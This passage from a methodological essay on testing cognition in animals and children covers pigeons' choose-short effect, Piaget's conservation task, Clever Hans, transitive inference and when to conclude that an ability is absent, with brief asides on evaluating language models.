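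But similarity alone doesn't explain all the results, so Zentall adds that the end of a dim signal may be too faint to reset the clock at once, and that a longer gap is more likely to reset it. To explain results between pausing and resetting, he suggests that animals may pause on some trials and reset on others, or that resetting takes time and a short gap can interrupt it. These additions are reasonable, but they make the explanation flexible enough to fit most results after the fact.

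Zentall finds a similar ambiguity in the peak procedure without any gap. When experimenters first introduce trials without food, pecking rises steeply towards the expected time of food but declines slowly afterwards. The decline becomes about as steep as the rise only after much more training. Many researchers have read the whole curve as a measure of timing, but Zentall suggests that the later part may show the bird working out that no food is coming on this trial. The slow decline would then reflect uncertainty about the kind of trial, and the bird's timing could be better than the curve implies.

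### Biases that remain when the intervals look different

If the choose-short effect came entirely from confusing the delay with the intertrial interval, it should disappear when the two look different. Pinto and Mota's review shows that it sometimes doesn't. Kelly and Spetch (2000) found that it persisted. Pinto and Machado (2011) also found the effect in *Short-term memory for temporal intervals*, where they made the delay and the intertrial interval different to test the confusion explanation.

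Pinto and Sousa trained seven pigeons to distinguish a 2-second from a 6-second light on a key. The houselight was on between trials and off during the delay. After delays of 5 seconds or more, the birds chose the "short" key about 59.5% of the time, whichever sample they had seen. This was reliably more than 50%, and Zentall's explanation does not predict it. But the bias was much weaker than in the classic effect, where accuracy after short samples stays high. Here that accuracy fell to about 60%, so the birds were mostly guessing. The study had no comparison group for which the delay and the intertrial interval looked the same, so we can't tell how much stronger the bias would have been if they had.

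They also tested whether a delay puts a bird in the same state as having seen no sample, which most explanations of the effect assume. When they lit the two choice keys without presenting a sample, the birds chose "short" on 75% to 79% of trials, or 84% to 94% if they first had to peck a key to start the trial. Both preferences were much stronger than the one after a delay, so the researchers conclude that forgetting a sample is different from never having had one. This is a problem for the general assumption, but less so for Zentall. He would not expect birds to mistake a dark delay for a lit intertrial interval, and so would not expect them to treat these delay trials as trials without a sample. He would still have to explain why any bias remained after the delay.

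A more direct problem is that preferences after a delay and without a sample sometimes go in opposite directions. In two earlier studies by Pinto and Machado, pigeons learned to make one choice after a 2-second sample and another after samples of 6 or 18 seconds. They leaned towards "long" after a delay and towards "short" when there was no sample. These birds may have started timing when the houselight went off at the end of the intertrial interval, and so added the delay to the sample. That would be a different misreading from the one Zentall proposed.

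Zentall's explanation also requires pigeons to treat a missing sample as a very short one. In most experiments they do so only partly, choosing "short" on over 90% of trials with a 2-second sample but on only about 60% to 80% of trials with none. Pinto and Salgado (2023), in *Searching for nothing*, suspected that the absence of a stimulus was simply unfamiliar, so they taught pigeons to time a dark interval between two signals. In one version of the task, six birds then chose "short" on 91% of trials without a sample and on 85% of trials with a 2-second sample. In another version, the figures for five birds were 81% and 87%. These results support this step in Zentall's reasoning, though the birds had learned a somewhat different task.

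Experiments in which the sample is a number of pecks give equally mixed results. In one from 1977, pigeons had no bias when the delay and the intertrial interval were both dark, and a bias towards the larger number when the delay was lit. In another, from 1989, pigeons preferred the smaller number, and did so more strongly when the delay was dark, like the intertrial interval. Pinto and Mota used samples of 5 and 15 pecks, with light between trials and darkness during the delay. Their pigeons showed no bias on average, but individual birds had different biases. Similar average accuracy after short and long samples in the lighting experiments therefore does not show that every bird was unbiased.

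### The coding account

Kraemer and colleagues proposed in 1985 that a pigeon might store a simple code, such as "short" or "long", and lose it all at once, rather than store a duration that can shrink. To test this, they gave pigeons three keys to choose from, one for a 2-second sample, one for a 10-second sample and one for no sample. If the remembered duration shrinks, a bird that has seen the 10-second sample should move towards the "short" key as the delay grows. If the bird loses the code, it should behave as if there had been no sample. The birds moved towards the "no sample" key.

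Zentall replies that the delays in this experiment looked like the intertrial intervals, so confusion predicts the same result. This seems right, so the experiment counts against shrinking but doesn't help us choose between the other two explanations. Pinto and Machado's 2011 study favours coding somewhat more. Their pigeons learned samples of 2, 6 and 18 seconds, and the errors over delays of up to 20 seconds suggested that the birds forgot suddenly. Coding can also explain a choose-short effect when the delays and intertrial intervals look different, since a bird might lose the code in any kind of delay.

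### The length of the intertrial interval

Zentall concedes that the confusion explanation cannot account for one result on its own. In their 1989 experiments, Spetch and Rusak kept the delay at its usual 10 seconds but changed the intertrial interval before some trials from the usual 45 seconds. After 75 or 90 seconds the birds leaned towards "short", and after 5 or 15 seconds towards "long". The intertrial interval ended before the sample appeared, and nothing unusual happened afterwards, so the birds had no new delay to misread.

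The relative-duration explanation accounts for this better. In training, an 8-second sample came with 55 seconds of background (45 between trials plus the 10-second delay), a ratio of about 0.15. A 2-second sample had a ratio of about 0.04. If the intertrial interval drops to 5 seconds, the background is only 15 seconds and the ratio for a 2-second sample rises to about 0.13, close to the ratio the bird has learned to call "long". But Spetch and Rusak acknowledge that this explanation also predicts that changing the intertrial interval should matter more when there is no delay, and in a further experiment with birds that had trained without delays, it mattered less. Shorter intertrial intervals still produced a bias towards "long", but longer ones had no effect.

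Zentall answers that the memory of each sample combines with traces of earlier ones. After a long intertrial interval, the earlier traces have faded, so the combined memory is weaker than usual and a long sample resembles a short one. After a short interval, the opposite happens. He uses the same mechanism to explain why birds trained with a 10-second delay choose "long" when the delay is shorter. This may be correct, but it is a larger concession than he suggests. If a weakened trace can make a long sample resemble a short one, then something like the shrinking he rejected is affecting the birds' choices.

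### Evidence from people

People can be told that a delay is coming and that they will have to remember a duration until it ends, so they are much less likely than a pigeon to think the trial is over. Even so, Lieving, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of delays on human performance on a temporal discrimination procedure*, report evidence of a choose-short effect in people.

Some psychologists had concluded from earlier human studies that the choose-short effect is specific to memory for time. *An ACT-R Model of the Choose-Short Effect in Time and Length* questions this. Participants compared two lines, either by how long they stayed on the screen or by their physical length, with another stimulus in between. Changing the length of that stimulus produced a choose-short effect for the lines' physical length as well. What a person sees during a delay may therefore distort a judgement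 without any confusion about the task. The human effect may have a different cause from the pigeons', but it makes it harder to argue that only misreading the delay can produce a choose-short effect.

The evidence supports a weaker form of Zentall's claim. Confusion between the delay and the intertrial interval can produce a large choose-short effect, and the crossed lighting experiment is good evidence that it did so in Sherburne and colleagues' birds. It is probably not the only cause, because biases remain when the two intervals look different, and the length of the intertrial interval also has an effect. His argument about how to measure memory is better supported. Pigeons that seemed to forget a 10-second duration within 4 seconds could still report it at better than chance after 16 seconds, once their training had included delays.

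## Finding out whether a failure is a misunderstanding

Zentall suspected a particular misreading and could build experiments around it, but most testers start with only a low score. To find out whether the subject misunderstood the task, they can look at its errors, check its understanding directly, ask in another form, remove auxiliary demands and vary the conditions systematically. Roughly this order makes sense because the first step needs no new data and the last can need a great deal.

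Much of what psychologists know about these steps comes from arguments over tests for young children. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised one of the best-known tests, the conservation of number. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes a typical version. The experimenter lays out a row of 10 red checkers and a row of 10 blue ones, each red checker opposite a blue one. The child agrees that the rows have the same number. The experimenter then spreads one row out and asks again. Children younger than about six or seven usually say that the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that they lack the logic to see that moving the checkers can't change their number.

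### The pattern of errors

Preschoolers typically pick the longer row, as Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) note. If they had no idea what the experimenter wanted, they would presumably guess, and some would pick the shorter one. Gelman and Baillargeon describe a similar error in another of Piaget's tests, in which an experimenter shows children a bouquet of six roses and four tulips and asks whether it has more roses or more flowers. Children nearly always answer "more roses". This would be correct if the experimenter had asked them to compare roses with tulips, so they may be answering that question instead.

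The tester has to look at each subject separately, because an average can hide a consistent rule. Suppose 100 children each answer eight two-choice questions and the group scores 50%. They may all be guessing, or half of them may be getting every question right and the other half every question wrong. A child who guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight wrong, so a few scores of zero would suggest that some children are following a wrong rule.

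However, a consistent error doesn't prove that the child has misread the question, because Piaget's explanation also predicts that children will choose the longer row. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* offers another explanation, that children may know better but fail to suppress a habit of treating longer rows as having more. The pattern still shows the tester which rule to investigate, as the pigeons' below-chance errors did. Scores near chance are less helpful, because the subject may have understood the task and forgotten the answer, or may have had no idea what to do.

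### Comprehension checks

A comprehension check tests whether the subject understands the task without requiring the ability under study. In the conservation task, the opening question, asked before anything is moved, can serve as one. JoVE's *Piaget's Conservation Task and the Influence of Task Demands*, a teaching demonstration, advises experimenters to exclude children who get this question wrong, since they may not have been able to judge number or length in the first place.

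This check can't detect the misunderstanding that matters most. The two rows start with the same number of checkers and the same length, so a child who thinks the question is about length will pass. *The determinants of strategic thinking in preschool children* has the same problem. The experimenters first spaced a row of six objects and a row of five so that the row of five was shorter, and a child who judged by length would again have answered correctly. A check is useful only if a child following the likely wrong rule would fail it.

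An experimenter could instead begin with a short row of six and a long row of five. But Cara (1990), in *Modeling the child's development of cardinality*, reports that the youngest children in his experiments often judged the longer row to have more even when nobody had moved anything. A child who fails this check may have misunderstood "more", or may be unable to compare two rows by number.

When a check does work, the tester can use it to correct a score. Let *u* be the share of subjects who understand the task, *c* their accuracy on the test, and *g* the accuracy of everyone else, who we assume are guessing. The average score is then:

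observed = *u* × *c* + (1 − *u*) × *g*

In an example with invented numbers, each question has two options, so *g* is 0.5. The subjects score 70% on comprehension checks that anyone who understands the task gets right. So 0.7 = *u* + (1 − *u*) × 0.5, which gives *u* = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the subjects understood the task. If the group scores 60% on the test itself, then 0.6 = 0.4 × *c* + 0.6 × 0.5, which gives *c* = 0.75. The group's score is only 10 points above guessing, but it is consistent with 75% accuracy among the subjects who understood the task.

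The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the others are guessing. They might instead guess on the checks but follow a wrong rule on the test. If this rule makes them right 40% of the time, *c* rises to 90%. If it makes them right 60% of the time, *c* falls to 60%. If the rule is always wrong, as choosing the longer row is in the conservation task, the formula gives *c* = 150%, which is impossible. A tester who gets an impossible result can tell that something is wrong with the assumptions, but an estimate of 60% or 90% would not reveal the problem, so the tester needs to look at the pattern of errors before using the formula.

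Many experimenters exclude anyone who fails a check. With a single two-option check, this would leave many guessers in the sample. In the example, 40% of the subjects pass because they understand and another 30% pass by luck, so about 43% of those who pass have not understood. If the experimenter requires three correct answers out of three, the proportion falls to about 16%.

Neither method shows how the excluded subjects would have done if they had understood. They may be younger or less able than the rest, in which case 75% accuracy among those who passed would be too high an estimate for the whole group.

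### Asking in another form

Adults rarely ask a question twice unless something has changed or the first answer was wrong. A child who hears the conservation question again may therefore change their answer. In 1974, Rose and Blank tested this by asking the question only after they had changed how the objects looked. According to a summary by ShortCutsTV (2011), a publisher of teaching materials, six-year-olds were right more often when asked only once.

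Samuel and Bryant followed this up in 1984 with 252 children. Some were asked the usual two questions, one before the change and one after, some were asked only the second, and some saw only the final arrangement and answered one question about it. The children who watched the change and answered once did best. Since they did better than those who saw only the final arrangement, they were probably using what they had seen earlier and not just saying "the same" out of habit. Older children still did better than younger ones, which a repeated question alone doesn't explain.

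James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suspected the experimenter's actions also misled children. An adult who says "Now watch" and deliberately stretches out a row draws attention to its length, so a child could reasonably take the next question to be about length. In *Conservation Accidents* (1975), they compared this procedure with one in which a "naughty teddy bear" escaped from its box and messed up the row. The experimenter acted surprised, then asked the usual question.

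Cara gives the results for 80 children. With two rows of equal number, 67.5% answered correctly after the bear interfered, and 41.25% did in the standard version, where the experimenter made the change deliberately. Every child did both versions, and the order mattered. Of the children who did the bear version first, 80% got it right, compared with 55% of those who did it second. Of the children who did the standard version first, 35% got it right. The first version seems to have affected what the children took the second to be about, so the difference between 80% and 35% is probably the better measure of the effect.

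Other researchers have found the same effect, though its size varies. In JoVE's demonstration with 20 children aged four to six, 62% of answers were correct with the bear and 12% without it. Light, Buckingham and Robbins (1979) tested 60 children using lengths instead of numbers, and found about 30% correct with the bear and 17.5% without it. Around two-thirds of the children failed both versions.

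Light and his colleagues also worried that children knew who was moving the bear. They devised a game in which two children competed to place pasta shells on a grid and needed equal amounts for it to be fair. The experimenter pretended to notice that one child's beaker had a sharp chipped edge and poured the shells into a wider one. The experimenter then had an obvious reason to ask whether the amounts were still the same, and 70% of children said yes, compared with 5% in the standard task.

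Critics have replied that the new versions may pose an easier problem as well as a clearer one. Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie (1983) tested 128 children and found 80% correct with the bear and 34% without. When they also required a logical reason for the answer, the score with the bear fell to 25% and the advantage disappeared. Cara suggests that an accident prompts the child to check whether the rows still match, and some children in another study did put the pieces back opposite each other. In the standard task, the child has to reason about whether the earlier equality still holds after the change.

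McGarrigle and Donaldson chose not to ask the children for reasons because they thought more conversation with the experimenter could influence later answers. This seems a fair defence. Explaining an answer also requires abilities beyond the one being tested, so a child who can't explain why the number is the same may still know that it is.

Moore and Frye's 1986 reply was more damaging. In the earlier experiments, a child distracted by the bear could simply repeat the first answer and be right. Moore and Frye therefore included trials in which a counter was added or removed. Children did worse with the bear on these trials, which suggests that it had distracted some of them from the rows. Cara adds that Moore and Frye found no reliable advantage for the bear with rows of seven, though other researchers did. The results with the bear therefore overstate how many children understood conservation.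 Rose and Blank's method is less open to this objection, because the children had no earlier answer to repeat.

Even if the experimenter's actions mislead children, this may not be the underlying reason they fail. Dockrell, Campbell and Neilson (1980) argued that children look to an adult's behaviour for clues when they are unsure of the concept or the words. A child with a firm grasp of number could ignore a misleading clue. On this view, misunderstanding the question is partly a result of limited ability, so the two are not competing explanations. This seems right, and it helps to explain why older children do better on the standard version.

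Psychologists have also reworded the false-belief test. In a typical version, a child hears about Jane, who thinks her kitten is in the kitchen when it is in the playroom. The experimenter asks where Jane will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the playroom. Siegal and Beattie (1991) suggested that these children took the question to mean where Jane must look to find the kitten. When the researchers asked where Jane would look *first*, three-year-olds did much better.

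A child could also take the word "first" as a hint that Jane's first attempt will fail. Because there are only two rooms, that child would choose the kitchen without thinking about Jane's beliefs. An experimenter can test for this with a story in which Jane is right about where the kitten is, since a child who relied on the hint would then choose the wrong room. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* instead keeps the story and the question the same but has a robot ask it. Children may wonder why an adult who obviously knows the answer is asking, and they may have less reason to look for a hidden purpose when a robot asks.

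### Asking how a fool would do it

A change of wording can also show that subjects understood the request but had a different idea of a good answer. In a study of reasoning among the Kpelle people of Liberia, Michael Cole, Joseph Glick and their colleagues gave adults 20 objects, including foods, tools, clothes and cooking utensils, and asked them to put together the ones that belonged together. The researchers expected four groups. Glick later described how people made pairs, such as a knife with an orange because the knife cuts the orange, and often added that a wise man would do it this way. When an exasperated experimenter asked how a fool would do it, the person made the four groups the researchers had expected.

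Glick's account is an anecdote, so it doesn't tell us how many people could have done the same. But a few clear successes are enough to undermine the claim that these adults were unable to sort by category, as long as the new question didn't give away the answer. Asking how a fool would do it doesn't tell anyone to put the foods in one pile and the tools in another.

Ivan Kroupin and Susan Carey make a similar argument about relational matching. In this form of matching-to-sample, the sample might be a pair of circles, and the subject must choose between a pair of squares and a triangle paired with a star. The squares are correct because, like the circles, they are the same as each other. Young children and many animals fail, and some researchers have inferred that they can't represent the relation "same". Kroupin and Carey argue that a subject may notice the relation but be looking for something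 else, such as a shared shape or colour.

Four-year-olds reportedly did better after practice at matching by other properties, such as size or number. This practice could not have taught the children what "same" means in a pair of shapes, but it could have changed what they looked for. It may also have helped in other ways, for example by getting them used to the procedure. The result doesn't show that animals fail for the same reason as children, since an animal might lack the concept as well as the habit of looking for it.

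### Removing auxiliary demands

If a new question makes no difference, the obstacle may be something else the test requires. In 1972, Rochel Gelman tested number without asking children to compare two rows after an adult had moved one. As Cara describes it, children first learned that a plate with three toy mice was the "winner" and a plate with two was the loser. The experimenter then secretly rearranged the mice on a plate or removed one. Of 96 children aged roughly three and a half to nearly six, most noticed both kinds of change but changed their minds about the winner only when a mouse was missing.

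The test needed both kinds of trial, because children who ignored all changes would have passed when the mice were rearranged, and children who were upset by any change would have passed when one was missing. The result is still limited to two or three objects, which young children can count easily. It shows that they know something about number that the standard task conceals, but not that they would apply it to rows of 10.

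Simplifying a test can also make it easier to pass for the wrong reason. In the late 1960s, Mehler and Bever used smaller rows than Piaget's and reported that 80% of two-year-olds, 50% of three-year-olds and 64% of four-year-olds conserved number. They concluded that children are born with this understanding, lose it and regain it later. But several groups failed to confirm the results when they controlled for the order of "same" and "different" in the question and for the experimenter's expectations. Some of the children who answered "same" seem to have meant only that the altered row was still the same row.

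With animals, testers have to start with more basic demands, such as whether the animal can see the stimuli. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, most male marmosets can't tell red from green, while most females can. If a tester used red and green cups, a difference in colour vision could look like a difference in intelligence. Some researchers have switched to yellow and blue, or to black and white.

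A less obvious demand affected tests of object permanence in dogs. In the invisible displacement task, the experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that could work out what had happened should look behind the screen. Dogs often failed, and early researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, say the container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the reward.

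Müller and colleagues (2014) found that using such a device also hurt dogs' performance when the displacement was visible. A dog that can see where the reward goes doesn't need to infer hidden movement, so the drop must come from the device. Dogs might still fail the invisible version without it, but Voudouris and colleagues note that later studies using several independent measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

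They give a comparable example from language models, some of which did badly at arithmetic with large numbers. These models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may form a single token while a longer one is split awkwardly. Accuracy rose greatly when researchers reduced this problem. The models had more difficulty with the form in which they received the numbers than with the arithmetic.

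### Varying conditions systematically

A tester can't always remove an auxiliary demand or make it equal for every subject. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman met this problem when he compared learning in fish and rats. A fish that learns less well than a rat may just be less hungry, and there is no obvious way to make the two equally hungry. Bitterman therefore varied hunger over a wide range in both species, a method he called control by systematic variation. If the fish does worse at every level, hunger is unlikely to explain the difference.

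In 1975, he also suggested comparing how much animals improve with experience instead of how fast they learn. As Zentall explains, an experimenter can teach an animal to choose black over white, then repeatedly reverse which colour brings the reward. The speed of the original learning is the baseline, which should allow for differences in eyesight or motivation. But even this measure depends on the kind of stimulus, as the rats that did much better with smells had shown.

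The same method can test for a misunderstanding if the tester varies the cues that might suggest a wrong rule. Suppose an experimenter gives children two equal rows and makes one of three changes to the second. The table below shows which answers would be correct under three rules a child might follow.

| What the child does | Row spread out, nothing added | Row spread out, one counter added | Length kept the same, one counter removed |
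|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the numbers | Right | Right | Right |
| Compares the lengths | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Repeats the first answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each rule gives a different pattern. The standard task uses only the first change, so it can't distinguish a child who compares the numbers from one who repeats the first answer. The experimenter could also vary who makes the change and how often the child hears the question. But five features with three settings each give 243 combinations, and a sceptic can always propose a sixth feature. Larsen objected in 1977 that the argument for hidden competence is unfalsifiable for this reason, so a tester also needs a rule for when to stop revising the test.

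A single laboratory is unlikely to run hundreds of versions of a test, but many laboratories together may have run enough to compare. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) compared versions of the false-belief task by combining 178 studies. Some changes to the task helped, such as telling the child that somebody had moved the object to trick the character. But children improved with age across versions and countries. At two and a half, they were wrong more than 80% of the time, and at about three years and eight months they were right half the time. A model that included age, country and four features of the task accounted for 55% of the variation in scores.

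Wellman and his colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief changes in these years. The age difference persisted in the clearer versions, but it should have disappeared if younger children failed only because the question confused them. This is a strong argument against treating Siegal and Beattie's rewording as a full explanation. However, older children are probably also better at working out what an adult wants, which could produce some improvement with age in every version. The studies also differed in many ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning children to versions would. A defender of early competence could still be right, but would need to explain why the youngest children gave the same wrong answer in so many different versions.

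## Checking a success, and deciding when an ability is absent

A high score needs checking too, because a subject may reach the right answers by solving a different task from the one the tester set. The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse who in 1904 seemed able to read, add, identify musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. He usually answered by tapping his right forefoot. People other than his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, could also get correct answers from him, so the crowds who came to watch had some reason to be impressed.

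### How Pfungst tested Clever Hans

In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst compared tests in which the questioner knew the answer with tests in which nobody present did. To test reading, the experimenters showed Hans numbers on cards. He tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 tests when only Hans could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total. He got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right. Since Hans got nearly all the repeated sums right, tiredness or stubbornness did not explain his earlier mistakes.

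Pfungst then used large blinders to find out whether Hans was relying on his eyes. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. In 39 of 108 earlier tests with smaller blinders, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peeked, and he was right in 72% of those 39. If we added them to the 25 earlier tests in which he definitely saw nothing, Hans would appear to have answered correctly more than half the time without seeing the questioner.

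Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner involuntarily jerked his head up a little, and Hans stopped. Observers with stopwatches usually found that the head moved before the horse reacted, though the timings for von Osten were less clear because his movements were small. Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. If he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

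The cue also explained behaviour that had looked like thinking. If the questioner's head moved slightly late, Hans might start lowering his foot for another tap, then pull it back at the last moment. Spectators could easily believe he had noticed his own mistake.

Testers now guard against such cues with blind testing, in which nobody who could influence the subject, including bystanders, knows the right answer. In a test of the calendar, Hans gave the correct day for 4 of 14 dates, and Pfungst discovered that the horse's keeper was present and knew the days for those dates. Blind testing doesn't remove clues in the test materials or correct a wrong rule that the subject learned in training.

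Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count. His experiments show that Hans did not need to count to give his usual answers, but they are weaker evidence about what Hans could have learned. If Hans took the task to be tapping until the questioner straightened up, a questioner who didn't know when to straighten up gave him no useful cue for when to stop. In a series of number cards with von Osten as the questioner, all five answers Hans gave when von Osten didn't know the number were too high, such as 14 taps for an 8. A horse that could count a little might have made the same errors, though we have no reason to think that Hans could count.

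### Pigeons that prefer B to D

Even a perfectly blind test can't exclude the possibility that the subject is following a rule it learned from its rewards. Tests of transitive inference have this problem. In these tests, animals learn to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then choose between B and D.

Five is the smallest number of options that makes the test useful. With three options, A, B and C, the only new pair is A and C, and an animal could choose A simply because it has always brought a reward. With four, every new pair includes A or D, the ends of the order. With five, there is one new pair, B and D, in which each option has brought a reward in one training pair and not in the other. Some researchers have therefore called a preference for B "unambiguous evidence" of inference, but Allen (2006) argues that it is still ambiguous.

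One reason is that an animal's rewards depend on its own choices during training. Because A always brings a reward, a pigeon may quickly learn not to choose B when A is available. C brings a reward in only one of its two pairs, so the pigeon may take longer to learn that C is better than D. It would then make more unrewarded choices of D than of B, and prefer B for that reason alone.

However, Zentall and his colleagues found in 1995 that pigeons' reward histories did not correlate with the transitive inference effect. Experiments that deliberately favoured D also count against this explanation. In one, crows saw another stimulus after each choice. The sizes of these stimuli followed the order from A to E for one group and were all the same for the other. The first group strongly preferred B to D although D had the better record of rewards, while the second group chose at about chance.

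Lazareva and Wasserman (2006), in *Effect of stimulus orderability and reinforcement history on transitive responding in pigeons*, tried to replicate this with coloured squares. In their experiment, pigeons still preferred B after many extra trials with D and E. They later tried to measure how strongly the birds associated each option with reward, in *Transitive inference in pigeons: measuring the associative values of Stimuli B and D*. None of their measures correlated with the birds' choices between B and D.

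The value-transfer explanation is better supported. On this view, B gains more value from appearing with A than D gains from appearing with C, which is rewarded in only one of its pairs.

In another part of the 1995 study, the researchers trained pigeons on pairs that did not establish whether B ranks above D. The birds learned, for example, to choose A over B, E over C, C over D and A over E. Neither B nor D had ever brought a reward, but the pigeons still preferred B, as value transfer predicts. A pigeon could therefore pass the usual test without inferring any order.

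*Transitive Inference in Pigeons* (Weaver, Steirn and Zentall, 1997) describes the experiment that removed this advantage by rewarding only half of all choices of A, C and E. The table shows how often each option would bring a reward if a bird chose it equally often in each of its pairs.

| Training | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Changed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

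In the changed training, the options that appeared with B were worth no more than those that appeared with D. Within each pair, the earlier letter still brought a reward more often, so the birds could still learn the order. The birds again preferred B. Weaver and colleagues concluded that value transfer was not the only basis for the preference, and suggest that the birds may represent the options as positions in space.

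So value transfer can produce the preference but isn't necessary for it. Individual birds may also pass the test in different ways. According to *relational learning*, Drake University's summary of Lazareva's research, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, impaired only the pigeons that were not relying on reward values. A group average would hide this difference.

A broader sceptical view is that ordinary conditioning can produce transitive choices, even if researchers have not yet found the right model of it. Wynne, a psychologist who has defended this view, notes that an ability to rank foods would simplify an animal's choices, so we might expect many species to have something like it. The results so far rule out some simple accounts based on reward, but not all of them, and they don't show that pigeons reason about order as an adult human might.

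### Testing for a concept of sameness

In the 1981 replacement test by Zentall and his colleagues, the pigeons trained to avoid the match gave the useful evidence. They had trouble when the matching colour disappeared, even though it was the wrong answer. The pigeons trained to match also had trouble, but so would a bird that had only learned to peck red after red and green after green.

To find out whether the first group had a general concept of sameness or had learned to avoid each colour separately, an experimenter could use a sample colour that the birds knew from another task but had never had to match or avoid. This would remove the problem of novelty without giving the birds a learned habit to rely on.

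### Macphail's null hypothesis

A tester can usually think of another explanation for a failure too, and Macphail's hypothesis in effect makes such explanations the default when comparing species. He presented his claim that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence as a null hypothesis, an assumption of no difference that researchers keep until the evidence gives them reason to reject it.

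The obvious objection to Macphail's hypothesis is that it is very hard to refute. If monkeys do better than rats, a supporter can say that the rats couldn't see the objects well. If an experimenter improves the display and the difference remains, the supporter can suggest that the rats were less interested in the reward. M. E. Bitterman disagreed with Macphail in a commentary, *Evidence of divergence in vertebrate learning* (1987). His method of systematic variation can show that hunger doesn't explain a difference, but the experimenter has to repeat it for each new variable that someone proposes.

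Macphail's supporters can reply that null hypotheses normally work this way, and that Macphail's led experimenters to look for obstacles they might have missed. This is a reasonable defence of it as a working rule. But if it has not been rejected only because nobody can finish checking the alternatives, that isn't evidence that species are equally intelligent.

Research on rats and smell gives the rule some support. Over repeated reversals with visual stimuli, monkeys generally improve more than rats, and rats more than pigeons. But Slotnick and Katz found in 1974 that rats tested with smells improved more than monkeys do with visual stimuli.

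The finding shows that rats can learn from repeated reversals much better than the visual tests suggested, and that we can't rank rats and monkeys from tests that use only one sense. It doesn't show that rats are cleverer than monkeys, because the comparison gives rats smells and monkeys visual stimuli.

Evidence from larger sets of tests is harder for Macphail's supporters to explain. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes studies that combined scores from many kinds of task across primate species. Species with larger brains generally scored higher, with lemurs and lorises at the bottom and great apes at the top. A problem with eyesight in one task would not produce this pattern across many. However, the tests could still favour great apes, because humans design them and great apes are the animals most like us in their senses and hands.

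### Nim and the remaining excuses

Raising the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky among people removed an important obstacle to his learning language, but he still learned only some signs and no grammar. Firestone adds that Nim's vocabulary was far smaller than that of people with comparable experience, and thinks the case makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Nim was only one chimpanzee, so we can't tell how much of his failure was particular to him. Signing removed the need to speak, but it didn't make the lessons natural for a chimpanzee. Nim may have understood signs as a way to get things from people, and if one or two signs were enough, he had little reason to learn grammar. Upbringing can also have lasting effects. In one study, chimpanzees raised in impoverished conditions for their first two years did worse as adults on a reversal task than chimpanzees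 raised by their mothers. Nim's upbringing was very unusual, though not impoverished in the same way.

Nim did learn signs, so he could evidently see them, make them with his hands and use them with people. Any explanation for his failure at grammar therefore has to apply to combining signs, not to signing in general. His case is good evidence that a chimpanzee does not pick up the grammar of a sign language the way a child does, but weaker evidence that no chimpanzee could learn any of it under any conditions.

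### When to stop revising a test

No experiment can rule out every excuse for a failure, but testers can make the remaining excuses unconvincing. For that, they need evidence that the subjects could cope with the test, agreement between different methods, enough trials, and a limit on how often they will revise the test.

The evidence that subjects could cope should come from a positive control, an easier version of the test that the same subjects ought to pass. In a memory test, the control might have no delay. A positive control can reveal problems with perception, movement or motivation as well as comprehension. Researchers should run the control both before and after the difficult trials. The marmosets that became less accurate on an easy task would have looked fully motivated if they had been tested only at the beginning. Pfungst's repeated questions served the same purpose for Hans.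 A control can't detect an obstacle that appears only in the difficult version, such as a delay that the subject takes for the end of a trial.

Different methods help with that problem if they have different weaknesses. If a helpful person points to food in two tests, an animal may fail both for the same reason, so the second failure adds little evidence. Failure in both a competitive task and a task without people would be more convincing. We can reasonably expect methods to agree to some extent. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* cites an analysis of 25 species that found animals' performance was repeatable, both on the same task and across different tasks meant to measure the same ability.

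Failing to do better than chance does not alone show that a subject lacks an ability, because a small experiment may miss a real effect. If a subject scores exactly 50% on *n* independent two-choice questions, the approximate 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that score, extends up to 0.5 + 0.98/√*n*.

| Trials | Highest accuracy in the interval |
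|---|---|
| 20 | 72% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 400 | 55% |

The tester should decide beforehand how small an effect would matter. If 60% accuracy would matter, 20 trials are too few to rule it out. Even 100 trials would rule it out only if the subject scored about 50% or lower. A tester would need about 200 trials to have an 80% chance of ruling out 60% accuracy when the subject is guessing.

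Failures also need careful interpretation when guessing would almost never succeed. A subject with a 22% chance of solving a problem on each trial still has about a 5% chance of failing 12 trials in a row. Researchers also can't judge a species by running many trials with one animal, so those who have few animals should try to repeat the experiment with another group.

Testers should write down which revisions they will try and which results would make them conclude that the ability is absent. Without this limit, someone who believes in the ability can always ask for one more version. More versions also produce more lucky successes. If a subject without the ability takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false success, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The same problem can affect evaluators who choose the best of many prompts for a language model. A success that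 appears after many attempts should count only if the subject can repeat it on new trials.

Researchers can also set criteria for ending a test session. In one study of marmosets, some animals became so agitated that they stopped paying attention. The researchers had strict rules for ending a session if this continued, and with these in place, the agitation did not affect the animals' scores.

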